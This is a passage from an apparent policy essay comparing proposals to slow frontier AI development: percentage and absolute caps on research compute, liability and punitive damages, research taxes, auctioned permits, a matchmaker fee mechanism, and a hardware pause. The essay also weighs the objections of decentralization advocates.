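A percentage cap doesn't limit the total amount of research a company does. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute reduces it by about three-quarters, but if the company doubles its chips every year, 15% of the new total will equal the original 64% after about two years. The percentages in Larsen and Dean's example include idle chips. If a regulator also counted idle chips, a company could comply with a 15% cap by buying 100 chips, leaving 85 switched off and using the other 15 for research.

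A regulator could instead give every company the same absolute number of research chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, lists both kinds of cap as options. They have very different effects on a large and a small company:

| | Company with 1,000,000 chips | Company with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Research chips at 64% | 640,000 | 64,000 |
| Under a cap of 15% | 150,000 | 15,000 |
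| Under a cap of 50,000 chips | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Under the percentage cap, both companies cut their research by 77%, and the larger one still has ten times as many research chips. Under the absolute cap, the larger company cuts its research by 92% and the smaller one by 22%, which leaves them with the same number of research chips. The smaller company can fairly complain that the percentage cap, which treats every chip alike, preserves its rival's lead. The larger one can fairly object that it paid for the advantage it would lose under the absolute cap, which treats every company alike.

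The percentage cap is harder to game in one respect, because a company gains nothing under it by splitting up. Under the absolute cap, a company with a million chips could split into twenty companies with 50,000 each, and each could use all its chips for research. The regulator would need a rule about affiliates, like California's, to prevent this. A lawmaker can also choose an absolute number with particular companies in mind.

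But the percentage cap favours companies that have customers. A company that already uses 90% of its chips to run finished models for paying users would not have to change anything. A start-up like Safe Superintelligence, which had no product when it raised billions of dollars, would have to find another use for 85% of its chips, perhaps renting them out.

### Fixed caps and flexible ones

The AI Futures Project claims that a compute-based slowdown would apply equally to all frontier companies, and that a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. A company might still bribe officials to overlook forbidden research, but the project thinks investigators would catch such bribery more easily than a biased judgement about risk.

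The claim goes a little too far, because somebody has to define capabilities research. Suppose a company with a million chips uses 140,000 of them for undisputed capabilities research and another 30,000 to teach a model to follow instructions more reliably. The company is at 14% and within the cap if the second job counts as safety work, but at 17% and in breach if it counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean count any work that has some positive effect on capabilities, and concede that there are many edge cases. They say the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the other categories to make large advances. That may be true for safety, but the definition still determines whether this company is in breach.

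The AI Futures Project's August proposal has a clever way to avoid some of these judgements. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company could disguise capabilities research as safety research, but it would then be paying for work that its rivals could use for free. This is close to what Buterin means by a mechanism, because an incentive replaces an official's judgement. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The project therefore proposes starting the minimum at about 5% and raising it to perhaps 25% if the policy works.

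In the same post, the AI Futures Project prefers a much less neutral system, at least in theory. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require a risk below 1% a month. A good version would slow companies down only when they were dangerous and reward them for safer methods. By contrast, a constant cap on research would gain most of its extra time early on, when AI is less capable, although that time would be worth more later. But if an assessor put one company's risk at 1.1% and another's at 0.9%, nobody could prove bias, and the AI Futures Project admits that the risk-based system would be more vulnerable to a malicious government.

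Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the fixed kind of limit unconditional and the flexible kind conditional. He notes that a conditional limit might require one company to slow down but not another, or the same company to slow down one week but not the next. He thinks both kinds need audited disclosures, because a company could otherwise break either limit on unmonitored chips.

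Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei rejected compute caps and proposed blocking models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The waiting period comes closer to Buterin's standard than the thresholds do, because anyone with the records can count the days. However, the agency could extend the wait and would have to decide what "much more capable" means.

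CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. None of their announced commitments covers how they divide their compute.

A cap that binds only American companies would not be neutral between countries, and critics expect that it would let China overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than they think. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, and the article estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models and methods. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on compute would erase much of the American lead but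 probably not all of it.

A limit could also be dangerous if it collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if a deal paused software progress while companies kept adding chips, an intelligence explosion would be much faster if the deal broke down. A research cap carries the same risk, because a company with a million chips could go from using 150,000 of them for research to using all of them as soon as the cap ended. Buterin's pause does too, since the signatures would restart all the stopped hardware at once.

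### Liability

Buterin's first choice is to make people pay for the damage they cause with AI. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would want tools that stay under human control. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that offer or develop the model. His most unusual suggestion is to hold computer owners liable if an AI hacks their machines and uses them in a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security, but a small clinic could owe damages for failing to stop an AI that had also beaten professional security teams.

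A rule that people must pay for the harm they cause names nobody and would rarely need changing, but courts have to make difficult judgements when they apply it. Under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and two juries can answer differently. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so the court doesn't have to decide that question. Aguirre would reserve strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and keep fault-based liability for systems that lack one of the three. Courts or officials would then have to decide how general a system must be for strict liability to apply.

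In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil and Arnold consider liability well suited to uncertainty, which fits Buterin's argument that it avoids overfitting. They call it a risky bet to shield companies from ordinary liability while nobody knows how large the risks are or how to reduce them reliably. Amodei partly agrees, in that he doesn't want regulation to exempt companies from civil claims.

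The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. A developer worth $1 trillion would expect to pay the full $10 billion. The same rule restrains richer companies much more than poorer ones, even when their models are equally dangerous.

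Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest ones. In a 2024 paper, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked an uninsurable catastrophe. If a court thought such an accident had a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, it could add $1 billion to the award. That would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but nobody could check whether the court's estimate was right. There might be no court after an irreversible catastrophe, and Aguirre concludes that preventing such large risks will also require regulation.

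### Putting a price on research

A tax could discourage dangerous work without waiting for an accident. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, if it equals the harm an activity does to other people. Companies would all pay the same rate and wouldn't need anyone's permission to do the research. At $1 for each hour a chip spends on capabilities research, the larger company in the table above would pay $5.6 billion a year if it kept 640,000 chips on research, and the smaller one would pay $560 million for its 64,000.

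Nobody knows how much research a given tax would prevent, and companies that expect to win an enormous market might pay it and carry on. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a limit on quantity is better than a tax when a small excess does much more harm than a small shortfall. This condition probably holds for some dangers of AI, since a little too much research could produce a system that nobody can control.

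*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the two. It proposes an absolute cap on a company's research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. A progressive tax takes more from the companies that do the most research, which may well match the danger they pose. But a tax with five brackets has five rates and four boundaries, and a lawmaker could adjust those nine numbers to put heavy pressure on a single mid-sized company.

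Auctioned permits fix the quantity and let the price vary. A government could sell the right to use 165,000 chips for research each year, the total that the 15% cap allows the two companies in the table. Newcomers could bid, but the largest company might buy all the permits to keep its rivals out. At $20,000 each, the permits would cost $3.3 billion, which is less than some companies would pay to be the only one doing research. Limiting how many permits each bidder can buy would prevent this, and American regulators had a similar limit on mobile-phone spectrum until 2003. But companies would then have another number to lobby about.

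Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a fee that companies would pay voluntarily. He starts from a model by Tan (2025) in which two developers race even when both expect to lose. Suppose the first to release an AI pays $10 billion to build it and gets 80% of the prize, while the second gets the other 20%. The AI has a 20% chance of being unsafe, in which case nobody gets a prize and each developer loses $100 billion. If the prize is worth $30 billion, the first developer expects to lose $10.8 billion and the second $15.2 billion. Each expects to lose less by being first, so they race. With the other numbers fixed, this happens for any prize between about $21 billion and $47 billion, which Kapelko calls the "Suicide Region". This region disappears if the AI's chance of being safe rises to about 97%.

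In Kapelko's scheme, an independent matchmaker would arrange deals in which developers share computing power, data and discoveries. The deals would make both developers richer but speed up the race, so the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the extra expected damage. If a deal lowered the chance of a safe release by one percentage point and a failure would cost $100 billion, the fee would be $1 billion. The matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers would pay because arranging and policing deals themselves would cost more, and anyone caught bypassing the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

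Kapelko proves that under his assumptions the research eventually makes AI safe enough to close the Suicide Region. The proof depends on the research not making AI much more capable, and he shows that if it does, arranging more deals doesn't help. The scheme has other problems by Buterin's standard. Nobody can measure the quantities that determine the fee. The matchmaker would choose which companies to bring together and which researchers to pay, much like Buterin's committee for curing cancer. If it paired the two leading developers, a third could fall further behind.

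### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Names nobody | Verifiable | Simple | Changes rarely | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware pause | Strong: the same signatures run all covered chips | Partial: signatures can be public, but secret chips may exist | Strong: everything runs or everything stops | Partial: the design is fixed, but three bodies choose when to stop | Partial: a huge cut, but only once most chips have the device |
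| 15% cap on research | Strong: one percentage for every company | Partial: auditors see the records, the public sees totals | Partial: one number, but a long definition of research | Partial: it needs no update for better chips, but its designers want to replace it | Partial: an estimated delay of one year |
| Equal absolute cap | Partial: the number decides which companies it binds | Partial: the same audits, plus checks on who owns whom | Partial: it also needs a rule on affiliates | Weak: better chips soon make the number outdated | Partial: it restrains the largest companies, but new ones add to the total |
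| Liability | Strong: whoever causes harm pays | Partial: trials are public, many settlements are secret | Partial: a short principle, applied case by case | Strong: the principle can last for decades | Weak: it can't fully deter a disaster that nobody could pay for |
| Research tax | Strong: one price for all | Partial: it needs the same audits as a cap | Partial: one rate, but the same definition of research | Weak: the rate must rise if companies can afford it | Partial: nobody knows how much research it would prevent |
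| Auctioned permits | Partial: anyone may bid, but the richest can outbid the rest | Partial: sales can be public, but use needs audits | Partial: a total, a limit per bidder and a definition | Partial: the total needs occasional review | Partial: it fixes the amount of research if audits work |
| Kapelko's matchmaker | Weak: it chooses partners and researchers | Weak: nobody can measure the expected damage | Weak: the fee depends on several uncertain estimates | Weak: the estimates change constantly | Weak: it speeds up the race first and may not slow it later |

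The hardware pause comes closest to passing on neutrality, and the 15% cap is the best limit that companies could start soon. Governments could use the cap for years before an emergency, while the pause would be a drastic response to one. Liability is nearly as neutral as either and could apply alongside both.

### Would decentralists accept a limit?

Many people who worry about concentrated power distrust all limits on AI, even neutral ones, because somebody has to campaign for them and enforce them. Buterin shares part of this worry. In March 2026 he distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded and that campaigns on AI risk. The institute had raised about $500 million by selling cryptocurrency he gave it. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes his fear that big political campaigns could solve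 problems "in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". He warned that governments might ban open-source AI or back one "approved" company, and wrote that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

Buterin reports that the institute defended its turn to politics by saying the situation had changed since 2021, because artificial general intelligence was approaching and AI companies had enormous lobbying budgets. His warning also counts against his own proposed pause, since persuading the chip makers and major governments to build it would take the kind of large political effort he distrusts. He could answer that his design gives the winners of that effort less power to abuse, but it would still depend on someone winning.

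Other decentralists go further. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai and releases open-source software, replied to *Frontier AI Regulation* with the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general model has so many uses that regulators could prevent misuse only by controlling access to it. The most powerful models would then belong to a few companies and governments, which he considered more dangerous than sharing them. He favored regulating harmful uses instead.

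Howard's argument is strongest against licences, because a licence lets some people build what others may not. It applies less well to a cap without exceptions, because such a cap leaves nobody with a stronger model than the rest. Buterin's pause might even help small developers, since it would not restrict home computers. Ten thousand home graphics cards that each sustained 5 × 10¹³ operations a second would perform 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Slow internet connections would make this difficult, but volunteers would be closer to the frontier than they are now, which would help decentralization but make the pause less effective.

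Buterin also thinks that enthusiasts for decentralized AI give too little attention to defence. If attacking is easier than defending, spreading AI widely leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone seizing permanent power by promising protection. His preferred remedy is to speed up defensive technology, and he recently gave about $40 million to research on secure hardware and systems. But AI safety advocates object that superintelligence might arrive before the defences are ready, and he finds this objection compelling.

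Safety advocates also doubt that companies will slow down unless forced to. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals would win its customers, investors and researchers. She cites OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, in which the company said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

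Some proponents of regulation have tried to include the decentralists' concerns in their own criteria. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, isn't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any intervention should not systematically disadvantage cautious developers or create a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A 15% cap that only careful companies adopted would fail the first condition.

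In an essay published a year before Buterin's warning, Aguirre argues that strict compute limits are compatible with decentralized AI. He proposes worldwide caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast the model runs. He thinks governments could enforce these caps without mass surveillance because so few companies make and operate the necessary hardware. The chips would report how much they compute without revealing data or models, and anyone could inspect the reporting software.

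Aguirre admits that as hardware improves, his caps would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single processors. Better algorithms might also force governments to lower the caps. Either change would bring the caps closer to the home computers that Buterin wants to leave alone, so decentralists who could accept them today have reason to ask for a guarantee about how small a machine they could ever cover.
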